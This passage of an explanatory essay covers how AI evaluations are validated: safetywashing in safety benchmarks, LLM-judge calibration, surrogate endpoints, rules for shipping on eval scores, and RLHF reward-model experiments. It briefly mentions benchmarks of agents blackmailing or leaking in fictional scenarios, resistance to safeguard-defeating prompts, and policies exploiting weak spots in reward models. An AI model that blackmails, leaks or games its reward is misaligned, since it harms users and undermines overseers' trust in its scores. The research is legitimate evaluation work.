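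They then correlated this score with benchmarks that developers had presented as measures of alignment or safety. The rank correlation was .79 for MT-Bench, which relies on an LLM judge, and .62 for the human votes in Chatbot Arena. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks correlated .68 on average. Training compute predicted MT-Bench results about as well as this score did (.80). A developer might therefore raise its MT-Bench score simply by training a larger model and then report the gain as progress in alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

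Their study had no downstream outcomes, so it could not show whether MT-Bench improved predictions of them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested for this kind of improvement with benchmarks for AI agents. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Holding capability constant, they then tested whether three safety benchmarks predicted three other results: success at customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

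Capability alone correlated .60 with task success. No safety score had a statistically significant correlation with task success after the adjustment, and the largest was −.23. One safety score, AgentHarm, did add information about another outcome, correlating .72 with resistance to the adversarial prompts. In AgentHarm, an LLM grades how far an agent carries out harmful tasks. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests and use graders from OpenAI, so the correlation partly reflects their similarity.

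The null results are hard to interpret because, with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about .62 or more. It would probably have missed a useful addition of .30. Correlations from small samples of models are also unstable. In an early result from seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour (−.64), but the correlation among 18 models was .02.

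Capability is a weak baseline for some outcomes. In Wang and colleagues' main sample, it correlated −.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, but only −.16 in a larger set of 40 models. *PropensityBench* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between models' ratings on a public leaderboard and their tendency to take risky actions. A safety score has to differ from capability to add information, but that isn't enough, because random numbers would also differ from capability and would predict nothing.

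An even simpler baseline is to give the same answer every time. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7 percent of the records are. Always answering "unsafe" finds every unsafe record and is right 52.7 percent of the time, so its F1 score is 2 × .527 / (1 + .527) = .69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

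### A short human check

A team could also skip the judge and have staff check a small random sample. Suppose 70 percent of the shop's conversations are resolved and staff can tell without error which ones are. If they check 200 conversations, the standard error of their estimate is 3.2 percentage points. The judge can score every conversation, but it passes only 90 percent of the resolved ones and fails only 80 percent of the unresolved ones.

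*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses a standard correction for such errors. The team uses the 200 checked conversations to estimate the judge's two error rates, then uses those rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate. The paper shows that this improves on the human sample alone only for some combinations of error rates and true pass rates. It does not in the shop's case, where the standard error is 3.4 points even if the judge scores an unlimited number of conversations.

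Using the same data differently gives a better result. Staff estimate what share of the conversations that the judge passed were really resolved, and what share of those it failed. The shop then combines the two shares according to how often the judge passes and fails conversations overall. This lowers the standard error to 2.3 points. In general, if the judge's verdicts correlate r with the true ones, m human checks become worth about

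m / (1 − r²)

checks. In the invented refund figures, the judge correlated .75 with staff, so it would make 200 staff checks worth 457. But it correlated only .13 with customers' behaviour. If the shop wants to estimate how many customers come back, the judge makes 200 followed-up conversations worth 203, and following up four more would be more useful than any number of judge scores.

This calculation requires the checked conversations to be a random sample of those the judge scores. A family of methods called prediction-powered inference applies the same idea more generally. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests such methods on data sets with human labels for 5 to 40 percent of the items.

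### Baselines measured with error

Holding a baseline constant fully removes its influence only if the baseline is measured without error. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, sales and deaths correlated .49. Holding the recorded temperature constant removed the correlation (−.02), but holding only people's ratings of how hot it felt constant, with a reliability of .40, left a correlation of .33. Ice cream sales appeared to add to the prediction of deaths in 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions.

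A judge can benefit from the same error. Imagine that the shop's judge ignores the agent's reply and responds only to how easy the request is. Easiness correlates .60 with the customer staying away and .70 with the judge's score, so the judge correlates .60 × .70 = .42 with the outcome. If the shop could measure easiness exactly, the judge would add nothing, because .42 − .60 × .70 = 0. Instead, an employee gives each request a quick rating with a reliability of .50. The rating correlates .42 with the outcome and .49 with the judge, and the judge appears to add

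(.42 − .42 × .49)² / (1 − .49²) = .06,

or 6 percent of the variance.

The 6 percent is a real improvement in prediction, since the judge and the rating together forecast returning customers better than the rating alone. But it does not show that the judge measures the quality of replies, and the judge still could not help the shop choose among replies to the same request.

Collecting more data makes the false conclusion more likely, because the leftover correlation is easier to detect in a large sample. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 cases, underlying correlations of only .20 and a reliability of .40, a useless measure would pass the usual significance test 76 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With a reliability of .80, it would still pass 25 percent of the time.

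Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for the reliability of each measure. With one noisy baseline, the main change is to divide r_yb × r_xb by the baseline's reliability. In the shop's example, the product is .21, and .21 / .50 = .42, so the judge's contribution disappears. If the shop wrongly assumed a reliability of .80, it would still conclude that the judge adds something. When the reliability is unknown, they advise repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values. The shop could also estimate the reliability by having two employees rate the same requests.

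The same doubt applies to the controls in the studies above. A message count measures length exactly, but it is a poor measure of a parent's eagerness to buy. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, which only partly reflects a model's ability to act as an agent, so a safety score could seem to add information beyond capability when it is only measuring the part of capability they miss. This probably doesn't explain AgentHarm's .72, because capability was almost unrelated to resistance to adversarial prompts (.08).

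A team that compares an old judge with its replacement by entering both judges' scores in one regression should test the difference between the two weights directly. The team may instead conclude that the new judge is better because only its weight is statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni show that when two measures are equally good, this reasoning can lead to the wrong conclusion more than half the time.

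## When a judge can stand in for an experiment

A team wants to know whether a new version of its support agent will leave customers better off. An A/B test can answer this, but it may take weeks, and it gives some customers the worse version. The team could instead run both versions on stored requests, have a judge score the replies, and release whichever version scores higher. The judge's score would be a surrogate for the result of the experiment. However, a change to the agent can raise the score without helping anyone, even if the judge can predict which conversations went well.

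In a well-known case from medicine, doctors in the 1980s knew that heart-attack patients with irregular heartbeats tended to die sooner, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned more than 1,700 patients to such drugs or a placebo. The drugs prevented the irregular beats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who took the placebo. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes this result as a dramatic example of how a surrogate can mislead.

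Irregular heartbeats did predict death, so a study that correlated the two across patients would have supported using irregular heartbeats as a surrogate. But such a study cannot show what happens when a drug changes the surrogate. Doctors have that evidence for blood pressure. Ellenberg notes that trials had amply shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new drug only has to lower blood pressure. However, a surrogate that works for one class of treatments may fail for another that acts by a different mechanism. A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. In a trial of interferon for a rare immune disease, the drug protected patients from serious infections, but the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain its benefit did not change.

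### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate must do, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, call a pioneering step. His main condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome. If S is the surrogate, W the treatment and Y the outcome, this means

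P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. In the CAST drug trial, irregular heartbeats must have failed the main condition for a surrogate, because if they had captured everything the drugs did, patients with fewer irregular beats would have died less often.

In the online shop's invented figures, 75 percent of customers stayed away, the desired outcome, after a conversation the judge passed, and 60 percent after one it failed. Prentice's condition requires each percentage to be the same for the old and new versions of the agent. If it is, and the new version raises the judge's pass rate from 80 to 90 percent, the share of customers who stay away rises from 72 to .9 × 75 + .1 × 60 = 73.5 percent. But suppose the new version only sounds more reassuring, so the judge passes more conversations in which the refund is lost. If 70 percent of customers now stay away after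 a pass, the overall share is .9 × 70 + .1 × 60 = 69 percent, three points worse than with the old version despite the higher pass rate.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. To meet it, a judge's score has to reflect everything about a change that affects customers. If the new version takes thirty seconds longer to reply, customers may give up on it, but the score from a judge that reads only the text will not reflect the delay.

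### Calibrating a model's predictions

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify, applies this theory to experiments in which a language model predicts how people would respond to each version. A judge's score could replace the model's prediction in this framework, which rests on two assumptions.

Surrogacy is a weaker form of Prentice's condition. It has to hold only among people with the same recorded characteristics, and if the team wants only the average effect, it has to hold only for the average outcome. Comparability means that a given prediction corresponds to the same human outcome in the new experiment as in past ones. The past data must also cover the kinds of people and predictions that occur in the new experiment.

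If both assumptions hold, the team can use past experiments to learn a calibration function, μ(x, s). This is the average human outcome among people with characteristics x for whom the model predicted s. The team then gets the model's predictions for both versions, converts each one with μ, and estimates the effect as

average of μ(x, s) under the new version − average of μ(x, s) under the old version.

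In the shop's example, the calibration function is just the two numbers 75 and 60 percent. Because calibration corrects the scale of the model's predictions, a model that always predicts ten times too many clicks is still usable.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and this randomness weakens the calibration. An unusually high prediction is partly luck, so the outcomes that go with high predictions are less high than they would be without the noise. The calibration function comes out too flat, and the estimated effect is too small. For a linear calibration with equal noise everywhere, the share of the true effect that remains is

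R = V / (V + N/K).

V is the variance of the model's average predictions among people with the same characteristics, N is the variance of repeated answers to one question, and K is the number of answers the team averages. If V and N are equal, a single answer recovers half of the effect and an average of ten recovers 91 percent. In a simulation with a deliberately noisy model and a true effect of .30, Persson and colleagues estimated an effect of about .02 from single answers and .28 from averages of 200. Averaging removes only random variation, so any mistake the model makes every time remains.

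A team can test surrogacy on past experiments by checking whether the calibrated predictions match the average human outcome for each version. A mismatch means the calibration has failed, but a calibration that passes may still fail for a new kind of change.

### Question headlines at Upworthy

Persson and colleagues tried the method on the archive of the website Upworthy, which ran 32,487 randomised headline tests between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that was not. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times. The researchers averaged the predictions for each headline and calibrated the averages on clicks from other tests, using one linear method and two that can fit curves.

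| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model's predictions, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Flexible calibration (boosted trees) | −0.072 | 62% |
| Flexible calibration (random forest) | −0.079 | 68% |

The uncalibrated predictions had the right sign but understated the effect by more than half. Linear calibration still understated it significantly. It also failed the surrogacy test on later headlines, where the average click rate it predicted was 3.8 standard errors from the true one. Both flexible methods passed that test, and Persson and colleagues conclude that they corrected the underestimate.

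The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the best estimate still missed about a third of the effect. Its shortfall was 0.037 points with a standard error of about 0.03, so the data are compatible with anything from no shortfall to one of more than four fifths of the effect. The random forest's estimate was noisier than the linear one, which also makes a shortfall harder to detect. The calibration used headline length as well as the model's prediction, so some of the improvement could have come from length.

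Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary of the research for a general audience, calls Upworthy a near-ideal test case. The changes were small differences in wording, the outcome was a click, and language models have been trained on a lot of text about what makes headlines engaging. The effects of changes to a product's layout or prices would be harder to predict. A calibration may also stop working when the provider updates the model. The assumptions are least plausible for changes unlike any the company has tried, where skipping the experiment would save the most. Spotify still sees uses for the predictions, such as discarding weak ideas before an experiment and making the results of human experiments more precise.

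The Upworthy result is also a single average over 417 tests. A model can be roughly right about questions in general without being able to predict which of two headlines will win a particular test.

### Four claims about validity

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks what a team must know before releasing individual changes without an A/B test. He distinguishes four claims about a judge's validity.

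| Level | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge's verdicts on single answers match people's | Agreement between judge and raters |
| Cross-system | The judge ranks different models as people do | Benchmark rankings compared with human preferences |
| Unit | Within one experiment, the score accounts for the whole effect on the outcome (Prentice's condition) | Score and outcome for the same users |
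| Trial | Changes that raise the score more also improve the outcome more | Score gains and A/B test results for many past changes |

Developers mostly check the first two levels, but a decision to release a change depends on the last. Health agencies have reached a similar view about drugs. NICE, which advises the British health service on treatments, says that an association across patients is not enough to validate a surrogate, in guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor. It recommends combining several trials to see whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome.

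Schultzberg proves that either the unit-level or the trial-level claim can hold without the other. Suppose four changes raise a judge's score by 1, 1, 2 and 2 points. In each experiment the score fully explains the effect on users, as Prentice requires, but the outcome changes by 1, −1, ½ and −½ respectively for each point of score. The four effects on the outcome are therefore 1, −1, 1 and −1, so a large gain in score is as likely to accompany harm as a small one.

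Suppose that every change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, but within each version the users' scores vary at random. The version a user had then predicts the outcome better than the user's score does, so Prentice's condition fails. Yet the average gain in score predicts the average gain in outcome exactly. The shop's validity coefficient of .13 across conversations therefore doesn't show whether its judge is good at comparing versions of the agent.

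### Removing noise from past results

To test the trial-level claim, a team needs the gain in score and the gain in outcome from each of its recorded past changes. Both gains contain sampling error, which makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is. Schultzberg illustrates this with a support agent and 200 past changes. The variances below are in squared percentage points.

| | Gain in judge's score | Gain in outcome |
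|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true gains | 4.00 | 0.09 |
| Variance added by sampling error | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Variance the team observes | 5.00 | 0.18 |

The R² between the two gains is their squared covariance divided by the product of their variances. Independent errors increase the variances but leave the covariance unchanged. The squared covariance here is 0.216, so the true R² is 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = .60, but the team observes 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = .24. It can recover the true figure by subtracting the error variances, which it knows from the standard errors of its evaluations and A/B tests, from the observed variances.

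In simulations with 200 changes, this correction removed most of the bias but left a lot of uncertainty. When the true R² was .5 and the noise was as large as the real variation, the corrected estimates had a typical error of .17. The correction also assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome, which may not hold if a team scores the same conversations in which it measures the outcome. When the two errors had a correlation of .5, a true R² of .60 appeared as .98.

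When a record contains only changes that passed an earlier check, a different error can occur: the estimated correlation can be too high, even though range restriction usually lowers a correlation. The remaining scores may vary less than the noise the team subtracts, which gives an impossible result that the standard repair turns into a perfect relationship. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of .6 was estimated as 1. A team can avoid this with a different estimator, but only if it knows the earlier check's rule.

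### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg uses the corrected relationship to set a rule with three decisions. The team ships a change without an A/B test if the chance that it won't improve the outcome is at most 10 percent. It drops the change if the chance of an improvement is at most 10 percent. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test.

In the support-agent example, past changes raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points on average. If all the gains follow normal distributions, the predicted gain in outcome for a score gain of x is

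0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5),

and the true gain scatters around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. The slope is the covariance of 0.465 divided by the observed variance of 5. For a risk of 10 percent, the predicted gain has to be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.28 points, and this requires a score gain of 2.94 points. By the same calculation, the team kills changes that lower the score by more than 3.02 points.

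With an R² of .6 (a correlation of .77 between gains in score and gains in outcome), the rule ships 14 percent of changes and rejects 6 percent, so four out of five still need an A/B test. With an R² of .3, the threshold for shipping rises to 4.84 points, and fewer than 3 percent of changes reach it. A judge therefore has to predict the effects of changes very well before it can replace many experiments.

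Only about 5 percent of the shipped changes in the example fail to improve the outcome, because most clear the threshold by some margin. A team that keeps revising each change until it just passes would lose this margin. The rule also depends on the distributions being normal. When Schultzberg gave one change in five a weaker link between score and outcome, the estimated R² was still nearly right, but 26 percent of shipped changes failed to improve the outcome.

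Pooling different kinds of change can create a relationship between score and outcome that exists within none of them. Suppose rewording the agent's instructions tends to lower both score and outcome, while replacing the underlying model tends to raise both, but within each kind of change, gains in score don't predict gains in outcome. In a numerical example of this pattern, Schultzberg obtains an R² of .81 when he pools the two kinds, although it is zero within each. He regards benchmark comparisons of very different models as the extreme case, since a judge that separates a strong model from a weak one may be unable to detect whether a small revision helped. A team should therefore define the kinds of change before it looks at the results, and estimate the relationship for each kind separately.

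Schultzberg also applied the rule to the Upworthy archive, using 183 headline changes from 183 tests. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. Sampling error could have lowered the measured R² by only about a third from its true value, and even the corrected R² was just .023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on the 100-point scale, so every change would have needed an A/B test.

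The judge rated informativeness while the outcome was clicks, and a headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks than a clear one. The result shows that a precise score can be nearly useless for predicting a different outcome, and that the rule gives a sensible result when this happens. It is little evidence against judges designed to predict clicks. Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten kinds, but each had only 9 to 27 examples, too few to establish or rule out a relationship for any of them.

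### A judge that is less accurate on the new version

Sampling error shrinks as the team scores more conversations, but some of a judge's errors do not. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of the conversations that resolved the problem (its sensitivity) and fails 95 percent of those that did not (its specificity). The old version resolves 63 percent of problems and the new one 65 percent, a true gain of 2 points. The new version writes in a slightly different style, and the judge's sensitivity on its conversations is 87 percent instead of 90.

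| Per 10,000 conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Really resolved | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Resolved, and the judge passes them | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Not resolved, but the judge passes them | 185 | 175 |
| Judge's total passes | 5,855 | 5,830 |

The judge's pass rate falls from 58.55 to 58.30 percent, so the better version appears to be 0.25 points worse. Scoring a million conversations would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. If the judge had been equally accurate on both versions, it would have shown a gain of 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign. Equal error rates do little harm, because they shrink every gain in the same proportion and do not affect the R² across changes.

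Judges can favour answers from related models, so replacing the agent's underlying model could easily change the judge's accuracy. An agreement study on the old version would not reveal this change. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, the observed loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

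Staff can measure the difference by labelling conversations from both versions, but to estimate a three-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point, they would need about 2,000 resolved conversations from each version. To find those, they would have to read about 3,200 conversations per version. They could then estimate the gain in resolved problems from their own labels, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, and would hardly need the judge.

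### What a release gate hides

Once a team starts shipping changes on scores alone, the selective-labels problem returns for whole versions of its product. The team still runs A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but it has no test results for the changes it ships or kills based on their scores. It can extrapolate from middling scores to higher ones, but it can't use its own data to check whether the extrapolation is right.

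A judge's scores are also most likely to stop tracking the outcome when they are high, because developers working to raise them may find ways that don't help users. Schultzberg simulated this with the support agent. From the seventh period on, improvements in the judged quality of replies helped users only up to two points, and further improvements made the outcome worse. The team still shipped about 19 of every 150 changes, but about 31 percent of those shipped now failed to improve the outcome, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10 percent. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulated runs.

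Schultzberg's remedy is to audit a random share of the changes that the rule would ship. The team releases an audited change but keeps some users on the old version to compare the two. This uses a little traffic but doesn't delay the release. The choice has to be random because staff might otherwise pick the changes they already doubted, and the results would not represent the rest. In the example, audited changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a persistent shortfall shows that the judge no longer predicts the outcome.

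When the simulated team audited 40 percent of its releases, it detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically after 3.5 periods. The number of harmful releases after the change fell from 59 to 23 per run. A lower audit rate would also work but take longer, and Schultzberg does not say what the best rate is.

### Calibrating cheap scores on a small expensive sample

A team can collect a few expensive labels for each new version instead of relying on past A/B tests. Landesberg and Narayan developed Causal Judge Evaluation for this purpose. A cheap judge first scores every answer from several policies. The team then obtains expensive "oracle" labels for a small share, often 5 to 25 percent, of the answers from one base policy, and fits a curve that converts scores into expected labels. The curve can also include answer length to correct for a judge's bias toward long answers.

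The converted scores are right on average for another policy only if the curve's errors on that policy average zero. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking this with 50 to 200 labelled answers from each policy. If a policy fails the check, the team should fit a new curve or report no figure for that policy.

They tested the method on five policies answering 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Uncalibrated scores ranked 90.9 percent of policy pairs correctly, and calibrated scores ranked 94.4 percent correctly. Four of the ten pairs should have been easy to rank because they included a policy instructed to confuse and mislead the user. Calibration made more difference to the estimates of each policy's quality than to the rankings. The 95 percent confidence intervals from uncalibrated scores never contained the true value, while those from the full method contained it about 95 percent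 of the time. The check also flagged the misleading policy, which the calibrated scores overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But the "true values" were GPT-5's average ratings, and the comparison included no downstream outcomes. GPT-5 and the cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, received the same instructions to rate each answer for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness. The experiment shows that a team can estimate an expensive model's average ratings from a cheap model's scores and a few of the expensive model's scores. If GPT-5 overrates confident wrong answers, calibration copies the error, and the check cannot detect it because it uses the same ratings. Landesberg and Narayan leave the choice of oracle outside the scope of their work, and say that in practice the labels would typically come from human raters or business results.

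The method could work with real outcomes as labels. The shop could check whether the refund arrived in 5 percent of its conversations and calibrate the judge on the results. But with a correlation of only .13 between the judge's verdicts and the outcome, the judge's scores would again add almost no information beyond those checks.

Calibration can also understate a real improvement. In the example of the old and new versions, 96.8 percent of the old version's passed conversations and 15.2 percent of its failed ones were really resolved. If the judge is equally accurate on the new version, the pass rate rises by 1.7 points. Converting the scores with the old percentages gives a gain of 1.7 × (.968 − .152) = 1.4 points instead of the true 2.0. The old percentages don't apply to the new version, because more of its conversations are resolved. Dividing the 1.7 points by .85, which is sensitivity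 plus specificity minus one, gives the right answer here.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness in their method when they tested it on preference data. When 30 percent of the labelled sample was positive, compared with about 51 percent of the test data, the method's estimates were too low by .14, while a correction based on the judge's error rates was off by less than .007. But when the proportions matched, their method was considerably more precise than the correction. The better choice therefore depends on whether the team expects the meaning of a score or the judge's error rates to stay the same.

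In a smaller experiment, Landesberg and Narayan did use an outcome, which was whether code passed its tests. GPT-4o-mini estimated each program's chance of passing, and they calibrated these estimates on programs by GPT-4o. Two of the four other policies failed the check. One was told to write faulty code, and the other was GPT-4o-mini itself. The calibrated scores overestimated GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by 6.5 percentage points.

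For the two policies that passed the check, calibrating the judge with 97 test results reduced the typical error in the estimated pass rate from 4.8 to 3.3 points. But both policies were GPT-4o with different instructions, and their true pass rates of 87.2 and 87.4 percent were almost the same as the base policy's 87.4. Testing 97 random programs from the base policy would estimate its pass rate with a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers could have used that estimate for both new policies, without the judge, and been about as accurate. Both policies whose pass rates really differed from the base policy's failed the check, so the experiment includes no case in which the calibrated judge correctly measured a real difference in outcomes.

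## Training experiments with reward models

The most direct test of reward models is to train one policy with each and compare the policies on a measure that doesn't use any of the reward models' scores. If the starting model, the prompts and the algorithm are the same, any difference beyond chance must come from the reward models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the ultimate test. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) The test is too expensive for routine use, so they ran it on nine reward models to find which cheaper measurements predict its result.

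### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Every policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts, most of them from users of Chatbot Arena, and had the model write 16 answers to each. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. The answer it scored highest for each prompt became the "chosen" one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one.

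The researchers then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, DPO calculates

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)), where D = log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)).

Here p is the probability the policy being trained gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability the starting model gave it. Training raises P. At the start, D is 0 and P is .50. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, D is 1.39. With β at .1, as in this experiment, P is then only .53, so training continues to widen the gap between the two answers' probabilities. The policy never receives scores for the new answers it learns to write.

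Chatbot Arena users compared the trained policies with each other and with some unchanged models, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

| Reward model | Human votes it predicts correctly | Rank correlation with people across 20 chatbots | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | .93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | .91 | 1209 |
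| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | .76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | .69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | .89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | .88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | .95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | .76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | .86 | 1172 |
| None (starting model) | | | 1178 |

The two middle columns come from 16,038 other Arena votes on answers by 20 well-known chatbots. The last column is a Bradley-Terry score. The best policy leads the worst by 44 points, which corresponds to winning about 56 percent of votes against it. Four of the nine policies scored below the starting model. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so training may not have harmed these four, but it didn't visibly improve them either.

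Accuracy on single pairs predicted the votes best, and the rank correlations hardly predicted them. Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the 20 chatbots almost exactly as people did, but it had the lowest accuracy on single pairs, and the policy trained with it finished near the bottom. A reward model that is often wrong about single answers can still rank chatbots well because its errors cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but training uses its verdicts one prompt at a time.

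Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories, such as mathematics or coding, predicted the votes better than its average accuracy across categories, with a correlation of up to .80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

### What nine models can show

Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of .77 between their benchmark and the votes. With nine reward models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .22 to .95. Sampling error in the votes contributes little to this width, since it accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the nine Arena scores. A narrower interval requires more reward models.

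The correlation of .77 is also the best of at least 74 that the researchers computed between the votes and different combinations of metric and category. A metric unrelated to the votes would reach .77 by chance in fewer than one in 100 samples of nine models, but with 74 independent metrics of this kind, at least one would reach it about 40 percent of the time. The chance is lower here because the researchers' metrics overlap a great deal.

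Overall accuracy on single pairs is less open to this objection, because it was the standard metric before the experiment. Its correlation with the Arena scores, calculated from the published figures, is .71, but it falls to .28 without the two Athene models. The relationship therefore depends largely on one family of reward models, and among the other seven, accuracy is a weak predictor of which policy people will prefer. Four of the study's authors had also helped to develop Athene, but this gives no reason to doubt the votes, which were blind. A rule that always chose the longer answer would have predicted 59.8 percent of the human votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models did.

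RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. This could be due to chance, since about 22 percent of samples of nine would show a negative correlation even if the true correlation were .30. The way Frick and colleagues selected reward models could also explain it. They picked models that scored well on RewardBench, and this range restriction would weaken a positive correlation but could not reverse it. However, they also looked for popular and recent models, and selecting on several qualities at once can change the sign of a correlation, as in the simulated university admissions. Another possibility is that developers tuned their models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2*, which introduces the benchmark's successor, offers some support for this, because scores on the old and new versions agreed less closely for other developers'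 models than for models the RewardBench 2 team had trained itself.

The outcome in this experiment is human votes, so rater preference is again the criterion. A reward model's accuracy on Arena votes predicted later Arena votes for the policy trained with it, and the policies were trained largely on Arena prompts. Frick and colleagues also measured how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Average accuracy on these tasks correlates about .60 with the Arena scores, again calculated from the published figures. Nine models are too few to make the difference between .60 and .71 meaningful. A shared preference for long, heavily formatted answers explains little of the result, since the order of the policies barely changed when the researchers adjusted the votes for length and formatting.

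### Similar accuracy, different policies

A simulation can supply many more comparisons, because it replaces the voters with a formula. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated

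share of the possible gain = (quality after training with the copy − starting quality) / (quality after training with the true measure − starting quality).

If training with the true measure raises quality from 2 to 5 and training with the copy raises it from 2 to 4, training with the copy achieves two thirds of the improvement.

The copy's accuracy correlated with this share at .75 for best-of-n selection and .64 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method in which the reward model scores the policy's new answers throughout training. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. It is stronger than most validity coefficients in hiring, but they found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, so accuracy would give a developer little help in choosing between two good reward models.

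Where a reward model makes its errors explains part of the spread. Accuracy at telling excellent answers from middling ones best predicted results for PPO, while accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones best predicted results for best-of-n selection. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO moves the policy further, towards answers that rank high. Accuracy in one subject also predicted PPO results in that subject poorly. In mathematics, the correlation was .61 for best-of-n selection but .15 for PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects answers to other kinds.

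The 90 pairs contain less information than 90 separate experiments because they all come from the same ten reward models. These models also differed only in how many of their labels were randomly wrong. Real reward models may have systematic biases, in which case two equally accurate models could differ much more than these did.

### Best-of-n selection and PPO disagree

*RewardBench 2* tests its own benchmark on both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n selection, the researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, six of which have checkable answers. 113 reward models then chose among the answers to each prompt. A reward model's benchmark score correlated .87 with the average result of its choices. The interval is narrow, about .82 to .91, because every reward model can score the same stored answers. However, many of the models shared a base model or training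 data.

PPO needs a new training run for each reward model, and one run took two days on 16 graphics processors. The team completed 17 runs, all starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that scored 54.1 on average across the nine tasks used as the outcome.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the policy's model family, with similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
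| Deliberately bad, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from another model, or with different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Across all 17 runs, the benchmark score correlates at about .72 with the result after PPO. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, the correlation is about −.72. The benchmark therefore identifies reward models that would ruin a policy, but it would have led a developer to the wrong choice among the other 14. For those 14, the benchmark score correlates at about .65 with the best-of-16 results. The three highest-scoring reward models made the best selections but produced the three worst policies of the 14 after PPO.

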